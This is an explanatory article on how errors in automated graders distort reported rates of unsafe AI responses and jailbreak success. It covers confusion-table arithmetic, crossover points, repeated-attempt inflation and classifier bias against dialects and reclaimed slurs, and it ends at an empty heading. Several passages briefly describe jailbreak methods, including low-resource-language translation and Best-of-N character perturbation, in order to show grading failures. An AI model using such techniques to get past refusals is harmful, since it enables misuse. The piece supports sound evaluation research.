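# Measurement error in the automated grading of AI outputs, and how to report it

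## What a grader does and how its mistakes are counted

Developers and outside testers usually measure the safety of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by counting unwanted responses. They send the model a set of prompts, label each response as having or lacking some unwanted property, such as toxicity or practical help with a crime, and publish the percentage that has it. Software now assigns most of these labels. A *grader* is an automatic classifier, or a language model given instructions, that labels a model's outputs; many papers call it a "judge" or an "autograder". Graders make mistakes, and the published percentage includes those mistakes. Much of the vocabulary for counting them comes from medicine, where epidemiologists have long estimated how common a disease is from tests that are sometimes wrong.

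Grading is automated because there are so many responses to read. The AILuminate safety benchmark, from the industry consortium MLCommons, has more than 24,000 test prompts per language (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*). One person reading that many responses at a minute each would need 400 hours. *JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites a research team that paid its annotators $27.50 an hour. At that wage, reading every response once would cost $11,000 for one model in one language. Many studies use several annotators per response, which multiplies the cost. Companies face the same problem, and eWeek reported that OpenAI uses an autograder to score the rates on its public Safety Evaluations Hub.

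### Three kinds of grader

The cheapest kind of grader looks for fixed strings of text. It costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result every time. OpenAI's developer documentation includes one that compares an output with a reference text by a chosen operation, such as "equal" or "not equal". In research on jailbreaks (prompts that people craft to get past a model's refusals), a string-matching grader usually searches the response for stock refusals like "I am sorry" and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. Ran and colleagues reviewed roughly 90 jailbreak papers and found that string matching was the second most common grading method, with 23.1% of the usage. But a response can avoid every refusal phrase and still contain nothing of use to an attacker, as Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*.

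The size and direction of the error depend on the list of phrases. On JAILJUDGE, a collection of human-labelled jailbreak attempts, one list that Ran and colleagues tested caught 94% of the harmful responses, but only 53% of what it flagged was harmful. Another list caught 4% of the harmful responses. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) describes a substring detector that labelled under 1% of responses unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones.

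A trained classifier is a model fitted to labelled examples so that it returns a category or a probability. Classifiers differ in how their output becomes a label. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) uses three and takes the majority label. Meta's LlamaGuard returns "safe" or "unsafe" directly. Google's ShieldGemma returns a probability for each of four policies, and the researchers label the response unsafe if any of the four exceeds 0.5. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, assesses refusal and harmfulness separately, and the researchers keep only the harmfulness label.

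A classifier's accuracy depends on what it was trained to detect. Researchers sometimes grade jailbreaks with moderation tools, which companies built to find toxic or offensive content. These tools do poorly at this because a dangerous answer can be polite. In tests by Ran and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation endpoint caught 3% of the harmful responses in JAILJUDGE and 9% of those in a second dataset, Safe-RLHF.

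The third kind is a general-purpose language model with written instructions, often a rubric. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) says this method is popular because it is flexible, since an evaluator can count something new by rewriting the instructions, without training anything. Some rubrics are elaborate. StrongReject, one of six graders that Mu compares, first checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the rest is. JADES splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions, scores the answer to each, and counts a score above 0.25 as a successful jailbreak.

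The wording of a grader's instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) compares several graders with human labels on 236 responses. A language model with a rubric written for each prompt agreed with the human labels on 95.34% of responses (11 disagreements). One with a generic safety prompt agreed on 87.29% (30 disagreements), and the classifier LlamaGuard 4 agreed on 84.32% (37 disagreements). The sample is small, and writing a rubric for every prompt takes more work than writing one generic prompt.

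Evaluators also combine graders by vote, but this helps less than they might hope. Ran and colleagues' five-grader vote did slightly worse than the best single grader on each of their two datasets.

### From one response to a percentage

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a response to a prompt that asked what dose to inject, from the illegal-substances part of a safety test. The model declined to name the dose, then gave specific details of how to make an injection safer. A refusal-string matcher would pass this response if the refusal used a phrase on the list, while a grader whose rubric counts procedural detail as harm would flag it. Anthropic calls its grading of this test "deliberately conservative" and reports that it flagged many such responses, including ones that discouraged drug use.

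At this point the response is recorded only as a 1 or a 0. Anthropic runs the test on prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages and reports a harmless response rate of 94.67%, so 5.33% of responses were not counted as harmless. The table doesn't show how many of those resemble the injection answer and how many are plain instructions for doing harm.

Whether the flag on such an answer was a mistake depends on the *reference label*, the label that evaluators treat as correct when they check a grader. It is usually a human verdict, which can itself be doubtful. The *true rate* is the share of responses that have the property according to the reference label. The *reported rate* is the share that the grader flags.

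Jailbreak research has its own name for a reported rate. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts to get past a model's refusals that count as producing harmful output. Ran and colleagues write it as

ASR = [E(x₁, y₁) + … + E(x_N, y_N)] / N,

where x is a forbidden question, y the model's response under attack, N the number of questions, and E the grader, with a value of 1 for success and 0 for failure. They distinguish E from an ideal "oracle" O that is always right. Only E appears in the formula, so two papers that attack the same model in the same way can publish different success rates because they chose different graders.

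### The confusion table

Suppose that a model has produced 1,000 responses, of which 20 are truly unsafe. The grader flags 90% of unsafe responses and passes 95% of safe ones. These values are illustrative; *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) uses the same pair in a worked example of its own, with "pass" as the positive label. Here "positive" means that a response has the property under count, so an unsafe response is a positive. On average the grader produces these counts:

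| | Grader flags | Grader passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Truly safe | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Statisticians call this a confusion table, and every rate that evaluators use to describe a grader is one cell or total divided by another.

| Rate | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | Unsafe responses among all responses | 20/1,000 = 2.0% |
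| Reported rate | Flagged responses among all responses | 67/1,000 = 6.7% |
| Sensitivity (recall) | Flagged responses among the truly unsafe | 18/20 = 90% |
| False-negative rate | Passed responses among the truly unsafe | 2/20 = 10% |
| Specificity | Passed responses among the truly safe | 931/980 = 95% |
| False-positive rate | Flagged responses among the truly safe | 49/980 = 5% |
| Precision | Truly unsafe responses among the flagged | 18/67 = 27% |
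| Accuracy | Correct labels among all responses | 949/1,000 = 94.9% |

The reported rate is more than three times the true rate, although the grader grades 19 in 20 responses correctly. Safe responses outnumber unsafe ones by 49 to 1, so the grader's small error rate on safe responses produces more false alarms than there are unsafe responses.

The false-positive rate is the share of safe responses that the grader flags, which here is 49 of 980, or 5%. It is easily confused with the share of flags that are false, which is 49 of 67, or 73%.

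The names also vary between sources. *AILuminate* (2025), the paper that introduced the MLCommons benchmark, calls the two kinds of mistake "false-safe" and "false-unsafe". *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) treat a correct answer as the positive outcome. Anyone who takes figures from a source that treats "safe" as positive has to swap sensitivity and specificity.

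### Why accuracy misleads

A program that labels every response "safe" would be 98% accurate on these 1,000 responses. That is higher than the grader's 94.9%, yet the program would find none of the 20 unsafe responses. When a property is rare, accuracy depends almost entirely on how a grader labels the responses that lack it.

A milder version of this occurs in real data. Mu tested the grader from JailbreakBench, a public jailbreak benchmark, on 330 responses, 73 of which human annotators had labelled as successful jailbreaks. Its accuracy was 85.5%, its precision 64.7%, and its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity) 69.6%. These figures imply that the grader flagged 85 responses, 55 of them correctly, and missed 18 successful jailbreaks. Calling every attempt a failure would have been 77.9% accurate, so the high share of failures in the dataset accounts for most of the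 grader's 85.5%.

Researchers often report Cohen's kappa to try to correct for agreement expected by chance. It is defined as κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of responses on which two labellers agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept its own overall rate of flagging but assigned labels at random. In the running example, p_o is 0.949 and p_e is 0.916, so kappa is about 0.40. The program that labels everything "safe" has a kappa of 0. For the JailbreakBench grader on Mu's 330 responses, kappa is about 0.60, calculated from the reconstructed counts.

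Kappa also depends on the mix of responses. If the grader from the example scored 1,000 responses of which 500 were unsafe, it would flag 450 of those and 25 of the safe ones. Precision would rise from 27% to 95% and kappa from 0.40 to 0.85, while accuracy would fall to 92.5%, all with the same sensitivity and specificity. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, a language-model grader and a human annotator reached a kappa of 0.86 on unsafe compliance. The 185 responses in that check were chosen to over-represent unsafe outcomes, so one should not expect the same kappa where such outcomes are rare.

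Kappa can also measure agreement between two graders, with no human involved. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) does this for seven safety graders and finds values from 0.033, which is barely better than chance, to 0.668. Low agreement shows that at least one of the two graders is often wrong or that they are counting different things. High agreement does not prove that both are accurate, because they can make the same mistakes.

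### Sampling error and grader error

The percentage in an evaluation report can be wrong for two separate reasons. *Sampling error* arises because the evaluators tested the model on only some of the possible prompts, and a different sample would have given a slightly different percentage. It would exist even if every label were right, and it shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of responses. *Grader error* comes from wrong labels. Adding more responses does not shrink it, because the grader mislabels the new ones at the same rates as the old.

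In the example, collecting more responses reduces the sampling error but not the error from the grader's mistakes, so the evaluator becomes more certain of a wrong number. With 100 responses, a standard 95% interval around the reported 6.7% runs from about 2% to 12% and just reaches the true rate of 2.0%. With 1,000 responses it runs from 5.2% to 8.2%, and with 100,000 it runs from 6.5% to 6.9%. As Fiedler explains in general terms, the interval narrows around the probability that the grader gives a positive label. That probability differs from the true rate unless the grader is perfect or its two kinds of mistake happen to cancel.

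Lee and colleagues note that existing methods for putting error bars on evaluation results treat the labels as true, so the error bars don't account for the grader's mistakes. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most pipelines either accept the grader's output as the truth or adjust it using rules of thumb, such as asking the same question in several wordings.

An evaluator normally can't see the individual cells of the confusion table, because only the grader has labeled the *test set*, the responses whose rate the report is about. Those labels give the bottom row, 67 flagged and 933 passed, but they don't show that 49 of the 67 are false alarms. To fill in the other cells, the evaluator needs a *calibration set*, a smaller set of responses that both humans and the grader label, from which to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues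 observe that because a grader is cheap to run, the test set can be made so large that its own uncertainty is negligible. The remaining uncertainty comes from the calibration set, which is harder to enlarge because human labels cost money. If it contains 20 unsafe responses, grading one of them differently changes the measured sensitivity by five percentage points.

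## How misclassification changes a reported rate

The reported rate is the sum of two shares: the unsafe responses that the grader catches and the safe ones that it flags by mistake. In the running example these are 1.8% and 4.9% of all responses, which add up to 6.7%. For any grader,

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

This is the rate that the evaluator would get on average, and sampling error comes on top of it. Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

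reported rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate,

which is a straight line. If no response is unsafe, the reported rate equals the false-positive rate. If every response is unsafe, it equals the sensitivity. For the running grader the line is 5% + 0.85 × true rate, so the expected reported rate always lies between 5% and 90%, however the model behaves.

| True rate | Reported rate | Error (points) | Share of flags that are false |
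|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | +5.0 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | +5.0 | 98% |
| 2% | 6.7% | +4.7 | 73% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 | 10% |
| 50% | 47.5% | −2.5 | 5% |
| 90% | 81.5% | −8.5 | 0.6% |

Sensitivity and specificity are the same in every row, so the change in the mix of responses alone turns an overstatement of five points into an understatement of more than eight.

### Where the error changes direction

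The reported rate is correct when the grader misses exactly as many unsafe responses as it wrongly flags safe ones:

(1 − sensitivity) × true rate = (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives the crossover,

crossover = (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity).

The reported rate is too high when the true rate is below the crossover and too low when it is above. For the grader in the running example, the crossover is 0.05/0.15, or one third. Among 1,000 responses of which 333 are unsafe, this grader misses about 33 unsafe responses and wrongly flags about 33 safe ones. These errors cancel, so the reported rate is correct even though about 67 labels are wrong.

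Lee and colleagues write the error, reported rate minus true rate, as (2 − sensitivity − specificity) × (crossover − true rate). The error therefore grows in proportion to the distance between the true rate and the crossover. In their example, a grader of question-answering accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. It overstates a model's accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and understates it when the true accuracy is above 75%. By the formula, a model that is right 60% of the time would score 66%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 84%. If wrong answers are counted as the positives, the same crossover is at a true rate of 25%.

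The crossover depends on the ratio between the two error rates. Halving both rates would halve every error in the table above but leave the crossover unchanged. A grader that misses half of the unsafe responses but wrongly flags only 1% of the safe ones has its crossover near 2%. It would therefore understate a true rate of 10%, while the grader in the running example would overstate it. A reader who knows only that a grader is "usually right" can't tell whether a published 10% is too high or too low.

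### The floor under rare behaviours

Developers of current models mostly hope to report low rates of unsafe responses, and when the true rate is low, most flags are false positives. With the grader in the running example, a model that never produced an unsafe response would have an expected reported rate of 5%, and a model with a true rate of 0.1% would have one of 5.085%. In 10,000 responses, the expected counts are 500 and about 509 flags, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of about 22 flags due to chance alone.

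Even with a test set large enough to remove chance variation, the evaluator would have to know the false-positive rate to within a small fraction of a percentage point. If the grader's specificity were 94.9% instead of 95%, the floor would rise by 0.1 points, more than the difference between the two models.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, work through this problem for Pinterest, the image-sharing platform where they work. Pinterest estimates every day what share of views went to content that breaks a given policy. A language model labels a random sample of items, and the estimate gives more weight to items that more people saw. The researchers apply the formula above and divide the error by the true rate to get the relative error:

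relative error = (false-positive rate / true rate) − (1 − sensitivity + false-positive rate).

As the true rate approaches zero, the first term grows without limit. Missed violations affect only the second term, and they can lower the reported rate by at most the share of violations that the grader misses.

The researchers plot this relative error for several false-positive rates and for two sensitivities, 0.90 and 0.50. Suppose that 0.1% of views go to violating content and that the grader has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With a sensitivity of 0.90, the reported rate is 0.19%, which is 90% too high, and about half of the flags are false. With a sensitivity of 0.50, the reported rate is 0.15%, which is 50% too high. The grader that misses half of the violations gives the more accurate rate because its misses offset part of its false alarms. With the same false-positive rate and a sensitivity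 of 0.90, the crossover is at a true rate of about 1%, so even this rather specific grader overstates every true rate below that.

These curves are calculated from the formula. Pinterest keeps the actual rates confidential, so outsiders can't tell how large the error was in its own figures. Dobi and colleagues report that staff write the grader's instructions to minimise false positives while keeping sensitivity above a set minimum. Staff treat an unexpected rise in a rate as suspect until they have rerun the labelling on the same items and specialists have reviewed the flags that contributed most to the rise. The false positives these specialists find are usually borderline material close to what the policy forbids, and rarely innocuous, so an inflated rate may still track something that users would rather not see. In many policy areas, ambiguous cases and changes in topic move the daily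 rate more than sampling error does, so labelling more items doesn't help there.

Few AI developers have published rates this low for real use. One that did is OpenAI, on 27 October 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of conversation:

| Signs in the conversation | Users active in a week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
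| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

HT World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a figure of 800 million weekly users. Of those users, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million.

OpenAI warns that because these events are so rare, small differences in measurement can greatly change the reported numbers, and that its estimates "may change materially". In a footnote, it explains that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the relevant conversations. It compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. For instance, a test with 99% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would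 flag about ten healthy people for each sick one. One in 10,000 is also the share of messages that OpenAI reports for psychosis or mania.

OpenAI gives neither the error rates of its detection system nor intervals around these estimates. If 0.01% is the share of messages that the system flagged, its false-positive rate can't be above 0.01%, because false flags alone would then exceed that share. But a false-positive rate of 0.005%, or one in 20,000 harmless messages, would account for half of the figure. Checking 5,000 harmless messages by hand wouldn't rule out that rate, since it would most likely turn up no false flags. The figure could also be too low, because the system may miss many people in distress. OpenAI calls the detection of suicidal conversations an ongoing area of research.

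### Differences between models

An evaluator might accept that the level of a rate is wrong and use it only for comparisons, to see whether a new model is safer than the old one. If the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models, this works, with a loss. Subtracting one reported rate from the other cancels the floor and leaves

reported difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference.

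*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) calls the grader a "linear filter" for this reason. The factor in brackets is Youden's J, a measure from medical testing that is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses.

For the grader in the running example, the factor is 0.85. If a developer halves the true rate of unsafe responses from 2% to 1%, the reported rate falls from 6.7% to 5.85%. The absolute reduction shrinks only from 1 percentage point to 0.85, but the relative reduction shrinks from 50% to 13%, because false positives add nearly the same amount to both reported rates. Missed cases alone would not change the relative reduction. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and no false positives would report 1.8% and 0.9%, which is still a halving.

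The false positives also add noise. With perfect labels, an evaluator needs about 2,300 responses from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 2% to 1% at the usual 5% significance level. With the grader from the running example, the evaluator needs about 12,800 from each.

Collot and colleagues recommend choosing graders by Youden's J or by balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity), which ranks graders in the same order. In one of their cases, two graders label the same 1,000 responses, of which 83 are violations. Grader A catches 63 of them and wrongly flags 133 other responses. Grader B catches 47 and wrongly flags 69. B has the higher accuracy, and its reported rate of 11.6% is closer to the true 8.3% than A's 19.6%. But Collot and colleagues prefer A because it preserves 61% of a difference between two models' violation rates, while B preserves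 only 49%.

That preference is less secure for rare behaviours, because Youden's J measures how much of a true difference remains in the reported rates, not the noise that false positives add. When the true rates of two models are near 8%, graders A and B need almost the same number of responses to detect a given small difference. When the true rates are near 2%, B needs about 8% fewer responses than A. Collot and colleagues also ran 100,000 simulated comparisons, in which choosing among three graders by balanced accuracy identified the best one for ranking models 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy. The true rates in that simulation were spread evenly between 1% and 50%, so most were far higher than a developer would expect in a well-behaved model.

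All of this assumes that the grader has the same error rates on both models. OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update cut the rate of responses falling short of its guidelines by 65% in difficult mental-health conversations. If the grader's error rates were the same before and after the update, the true reduction was at least 65%, because false positives make a percentage reduction look smaller than it is. But the update was meant to change how the model writes about distress, and the new style may be easier or harder to grade correctly.

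### When the order reverses

If the error rates differ between the models, the floor no longer cancels. For example, a grader might have a sensitivity of 0.90 on both models. Model A has a true rate of 4%, and the grader wrongly flags 2% of its safe responses. Model B is safer, with a true rate of 2%, but the grader wrongly flags 6% of its safe responses, perhaps because B discusses the dangers of a request at length before declining.

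| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 4% | 2% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 6% |
| Correct flags, as a share of all responses | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| False flags, as a share of all responses | 1.9% | 5.9% |
| Reported rate | 5.5% | 7.7% |

The safer model now appears more dangerous. A much smaller gap between the false-positive rates would have hidden the difference between the models, since a false-positive rate of 3.8% on model B would have made their reported rates equal.

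Fiedler found a reversal of this kind in real data when he compared two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. A larger model, Mistral Large, graded whether each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, led to the correct answer. The true error rates, known from the test's answer key, were 23.4% for Gemma and 28.2% for Qwen. The grader's results put the error rates at 30.1% for Gemma and 17.4% for Qwen.

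Most of the reversal came from correct answers that the grader marked as wrong. On the calibration questions, it marked 25.4% of Gemma's correct answers as wrong, compared with 1.2% of Qwen's. The 95% interval around the reported difference lay entirely on the wrong side of zero. A second grader, Gemma 4 31B, put the two models in the same wrong order. This is an extreme case, because both graders were barely better than chance on Gemma's biology answers. Mistral Large was also a poor grader on Fiedler's law questions, but it reported a difference of 2.5 points when the true difference was 2.6, because it overestimated both models by nearly the same amount. An evaluator who checked only that difference would have mistaken it for an excellent grader.

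The same thing can happen between attacks in jailbreak research. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three open models with 50 harmful requests. One attack translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, and translates the response back into English. A string-matching grader gave this attack a success rate of 96.0%, the highest of the eight, while a language model with the StrongReject rubric gave it 2.7%, the lowest. Disagreement alone doesn't show which grader is wrong, but the researchers also read the 50 final responses from one of the models, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request instead of answering it. The attack ranks first under string matching largely because that grader counts harmless responses like these as successes.

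### Counting a request if any response is flagged

The formulas so far treat each response as one unit. Jailbreak studies often send the same request many times and count it as a success if the grader flags any of the responses. Attackers can try repeatedly too, so this is a reasonable thing to measure, but it gives the grader many chances to make a mistake. If the false-positive rate is f and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false flag among N harmless responses is

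1 − (1 − f)^N.

| False-positive rate | 1 response | 10 responses | 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% |

If a grader has a false-positive rate of 1%, a model that gives 100 harmless responses to a request has a 63% chance of being counted as broken on that request. Keeping that chance below 5% would require a false-positive rate of about 0.05%.

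Real mistakes are partly correlated, which usually slows the accumulation of false flags. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 10% of the responses to one request in ten and never errs on the others, so its average false-positive rate is 1%. After 100 responses per request, nearly all the error-prone requests will have at least one false flag and the rest will have none. The reported rate for a perfectly safe model is then about 10%, which is lower than the 63% that independent mistakes would produce but still ten times the rate for single responses.

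Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of repetition on Llama 2, an older open model from Meta. They sent it their 50 harmful requests without a jailbreak. With one response per request, none of their three graders counted any successes. With 100 responses per request, the string matcher counted all 50 requests as successes, a trained classifier counted 80%, and the language model with the StrongReject rubric counted 50%. One of the researchers then read through the responses and put the figure at about 42%. That reading was informal and had no fixed criteria, so it is only a rough reference, but it suggests that the model complied with some requests it had refused on the first try, and that more than half of the string matcher's successes were false. Some of the responses were incoherent text that included words from the request.

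False flags could accumulate in a similar way in OpenAI's figures for users, which are higher than its figures for messages. Suppose the system wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000, and OpenAI counts a user whenever any of their messages is flagged. The false flags would add only 0.001 percentage points to the share of messages. But about 0.05% of people who send 50 messages a week would be falsely flagged, while the reported figure for psychosis or mania is 0.07% of users. OpenAI doesn't explain how it turns flagged messages into a count of users, so this example only illustrates how much the unit of counting can matter.

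A single flag is also more likely to be false when it comes from many attempts. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) examines this for the automatic checking of mathematical answers, where a "positive" is an answer that passes. When a model fails a problem many times and then produces one answer that passes, the chance that the pass is a mistake rises with the number of attempts. The same reasoning applies to flags for unsafe responses. If a grader with a 1% false-positive rate and no false negatives flags one in 10 responses to a request, about 9% of those flags are false. If it flags one in 50, about half are false. If it flags one in 100, false positives alone could account for every flag.

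Best-of-N, a popular jailbreak, repeatedly makes random changes to the characters of a request and resubmits it, up to 10,000 times per request in the experiments in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). Over that many attempts, a grader with a false-positive rate of 0.01% would have a 63% chance of flagging at least one harmless response. The researchers had people label flagged responses from five attacks, then multiplied each attack's success rate by the grader's precision on that attack. In the paper's main example, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before this adjustment and the lowest after it. The adjustment removes false successes but doesn't add back harmful responses the grader missed, because the annotators read only flagged responses.

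The same researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. The more flags a request has, the more likely it is that at least one is correct. If the grader's errors are random, a few extra flags are enough to establish that at least one is correct. But if the grader misreads almost every harmless response to a particular request, ten flags are hardly better evidence than one.

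## Why classifiers misread informal, dialectal and sarcastic text

When a grader misreads almost every harmless response to a particular request, the cause may be the style of the responses. Slang, dialect, role-play and sarcasm make words a less reliable guide to what the writer means. Much of the research on this concerns social-media posts, news headlines and television dialogue, so its results apply to chatbots' answers only by inference.

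### Words instead of intent

Many people have used the word "queer" as an insult. A classifier whose training data contained the word mostly in abusive posts may flag the sentence "We fought hard for queer rights", although most human readers see pride in it. The sentence comes from HateCheck, a test suite that Röttger and colleagues published in 2021. HateCheck includes hateful and harmless sentences that use the same slur or swear word for different purposes.

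In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) summarise Röttger and colleagues' results for reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection. The two fine-tuned language models and two commercial moderation services tested wrongly flagged about 60% to 82% of the harmless sentences containing reclaimed slurs. The same four systems made almost no mistakes on harmless swearing. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that training data contains plenty of friendly swearing but few friendly uses of slurs. If so, the errors depend on which uses of a word the classifier has learned from, and rude words don't necessarily cause them.

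Classifiers can also misread quoted abuse. "He called me an idiot, so I reported him" contains an insult, but the writer is complaining about it. A classifier that labels the sentence abusive because it contains the word "idiot" flags the person who was insulted.

Large language models still have this problem. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general-purpose models and four moderation systems on 300 social-media posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community labelled each post, and by majority vote about 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense. Cohen's kappa between the systems and the majority label ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the slur that Black communities have reclaimed, almost every value was negative, meaning agreement was worse than chance. A program that called every post "reclaimed" would have been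 59% accurate, and only two systems beat that, both when the prompt included definitions.

WildGuard flagged every post that used a reclaimed slur. The test was partly unfair, because WildGuard's developers built it for conversations with chatbots and the researchers gave it free-standing posts. The researchers also had to count a general "harmful" flag as a judgment that the slur was derogatory. Llama Guard 3's high flag rate on such posts is harder to excuse, because its written policy defines hate as content that "demeans or dehumanizes" people, which a friendly use of a reclaimed slur doesn't do.

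Improving the instructions may not fix this. Chance and Chang added a statement to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. The average violation probability fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but it also fell by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the change reduces false alarms at the risk of missing real abuse. For two of the general-purpose models, Llama 3 and WildChat, adding definitions worsened more labels than it improved. The models' explanations also repeated the wording of the definitions whichever label they gave, so a grader's explanation can repeat the evaluator's rule even when the label doesn't follow from it.

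### Missing context

"Oh, the suspense is killing me!" could be sincere excitement, but it looks like mockery in a sample prompt from *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance* (Gole and Miranskyy, 2025), where it is a reply to two people who are praising a president and looking forward to his next event. A classifier that receives only the reply lacks the context needed to determine whether it is sincere.

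A message's meaning also depends on who sends it and who receives it. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats", which is harmless from an older sibling planning a surprise present but a warning sign of grooming when an unknown adult sends it to a 13-year-old. The words are identical, so no classifier can tell the two cases apart from the text alone. The researchers know of no public dataset with pairs like this for grooming, coercion or scams.

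Classifiers sometimes misread satire because they lack general knowledge. *Small Wins Big* (Majumder and Sen, 2026) lists a satirical headline about the Oxford English Dictionary adding "Skype" and "coat". The paper's best classifier classified it as serious. To get the joke, a reader has to notice that "coat" is an old word.

A grader of chatbot answers can have more context than a classifier of isolated posts, because the evaluator can give it the user's request and the earlier turns. But it usually still lacks information about who the user is.

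### Training labels that penalise a dialect

"They been married ten years" is ordinary grammar in African American English and is not offensive. If annotators mark tweets in that dialect as offensive more often than other tweets, a classifier trained on their labels will learn to treat the grammar as a sign of abuse. It will also look accurate when its developers check it against labels from the same annotators.

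According to Sabadin and colleagues, a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues found that markers of African American English correlated with toxicity labels in widely used hate-speech datasets, and that classifiers trained on those datasets reproduced the pattern. Tweets in the dialect, and tweets by people who identified themselves as African American, were up to twice as likely as others to be labeled "offensive". Annotators called fewer tweets offensive when the researchers told them which dialect a tweet was probably in. This suggests that part of the error came from annotators not knowing how the writers normally speak. Also in 2019, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found higher rates of predicted abuse for African American English in all five.

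In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found the same pattern more recently in toxic-bert, a widely used open toxicity classifier. Its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for African American English as for standard American English, and its average "identity hate" score was 8.8 times as high. These ratios do not measure how much more often the classifier falsely flags one dialect. If harmless texts score 0.01 on average in one dialect and 0.018 in another, a threshold of 0.5 may pass nearly all of both.

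### Slang and spelling outside the training data

To many young Americans, "This food is gas" is a compliment. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) asked 211 students and several language models to rate this and other sentences on 40 questions, such as how sarcastic or concerning each one was. The models' ratings generally tracked the students' less closely for slang and sarcasm than for plain or emotional sentences, and larger models in Google's Gemma series were not much closer than a smaller one. The experiment measured how similar the ratings were, so it doesn't give an error rate for any grader.

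Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, measured error rates for three text filters. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite 2,400 harmless and 2,216 toxic image-generator prompts in five dialects of English, then ran all the versions through the filters. One harmless prompt describes a boy on a skateboard doing a "dynamic jump trick". NSFW-T, an open filter, gave it a toxicity score of 0.05. It gave the African American English version, with the boy "doing a sick jump trick and stuff", a score of 0.92.

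To test whether such a jump was simply a reaction to unfamiliar text, the researchers added random typos to the standard prompts until these differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did, by a numerical measure of similarity. The skateboard prompt with typos scored 0.04. Across all the harmless prompts, typos barely changed NSFW-T's false-positive rate, while dialect raised it from 15.6% to 32.4% for African American English and to 43.8% for Chicano English. The filter was therefore reacting to features of these dialects rather than to odd spelling in general.

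Kim and colleagues also trained a classifier of the same type on standard English alone. It averaged 95% accuracy but reached only 68% on the group of prompts where it did worst, and its false-positive rates on dialect and standard English differed by an average of 11.5 percentage points. When 1% of the training examples were in dialect, the difference shrank to about 0.1 points. It would probably be harder to reduce for real speech, because a language model wrote the dialect prompts for both training and testing, and no native speakers checked them.

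High scores on purpose-made test sentences can therefore be misleading. In *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025), language-model moderators averaged an F1 score of 0.92 on a synthetic version of HateCheck but did significantly worse on the hate and offensive-language parts of TweetEval, a collection of tweets. The comparison doesn't show that slang caused the drop, because the datasets also differ in topic and in how people labelled them.

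### Sarcasm in entirely positive words

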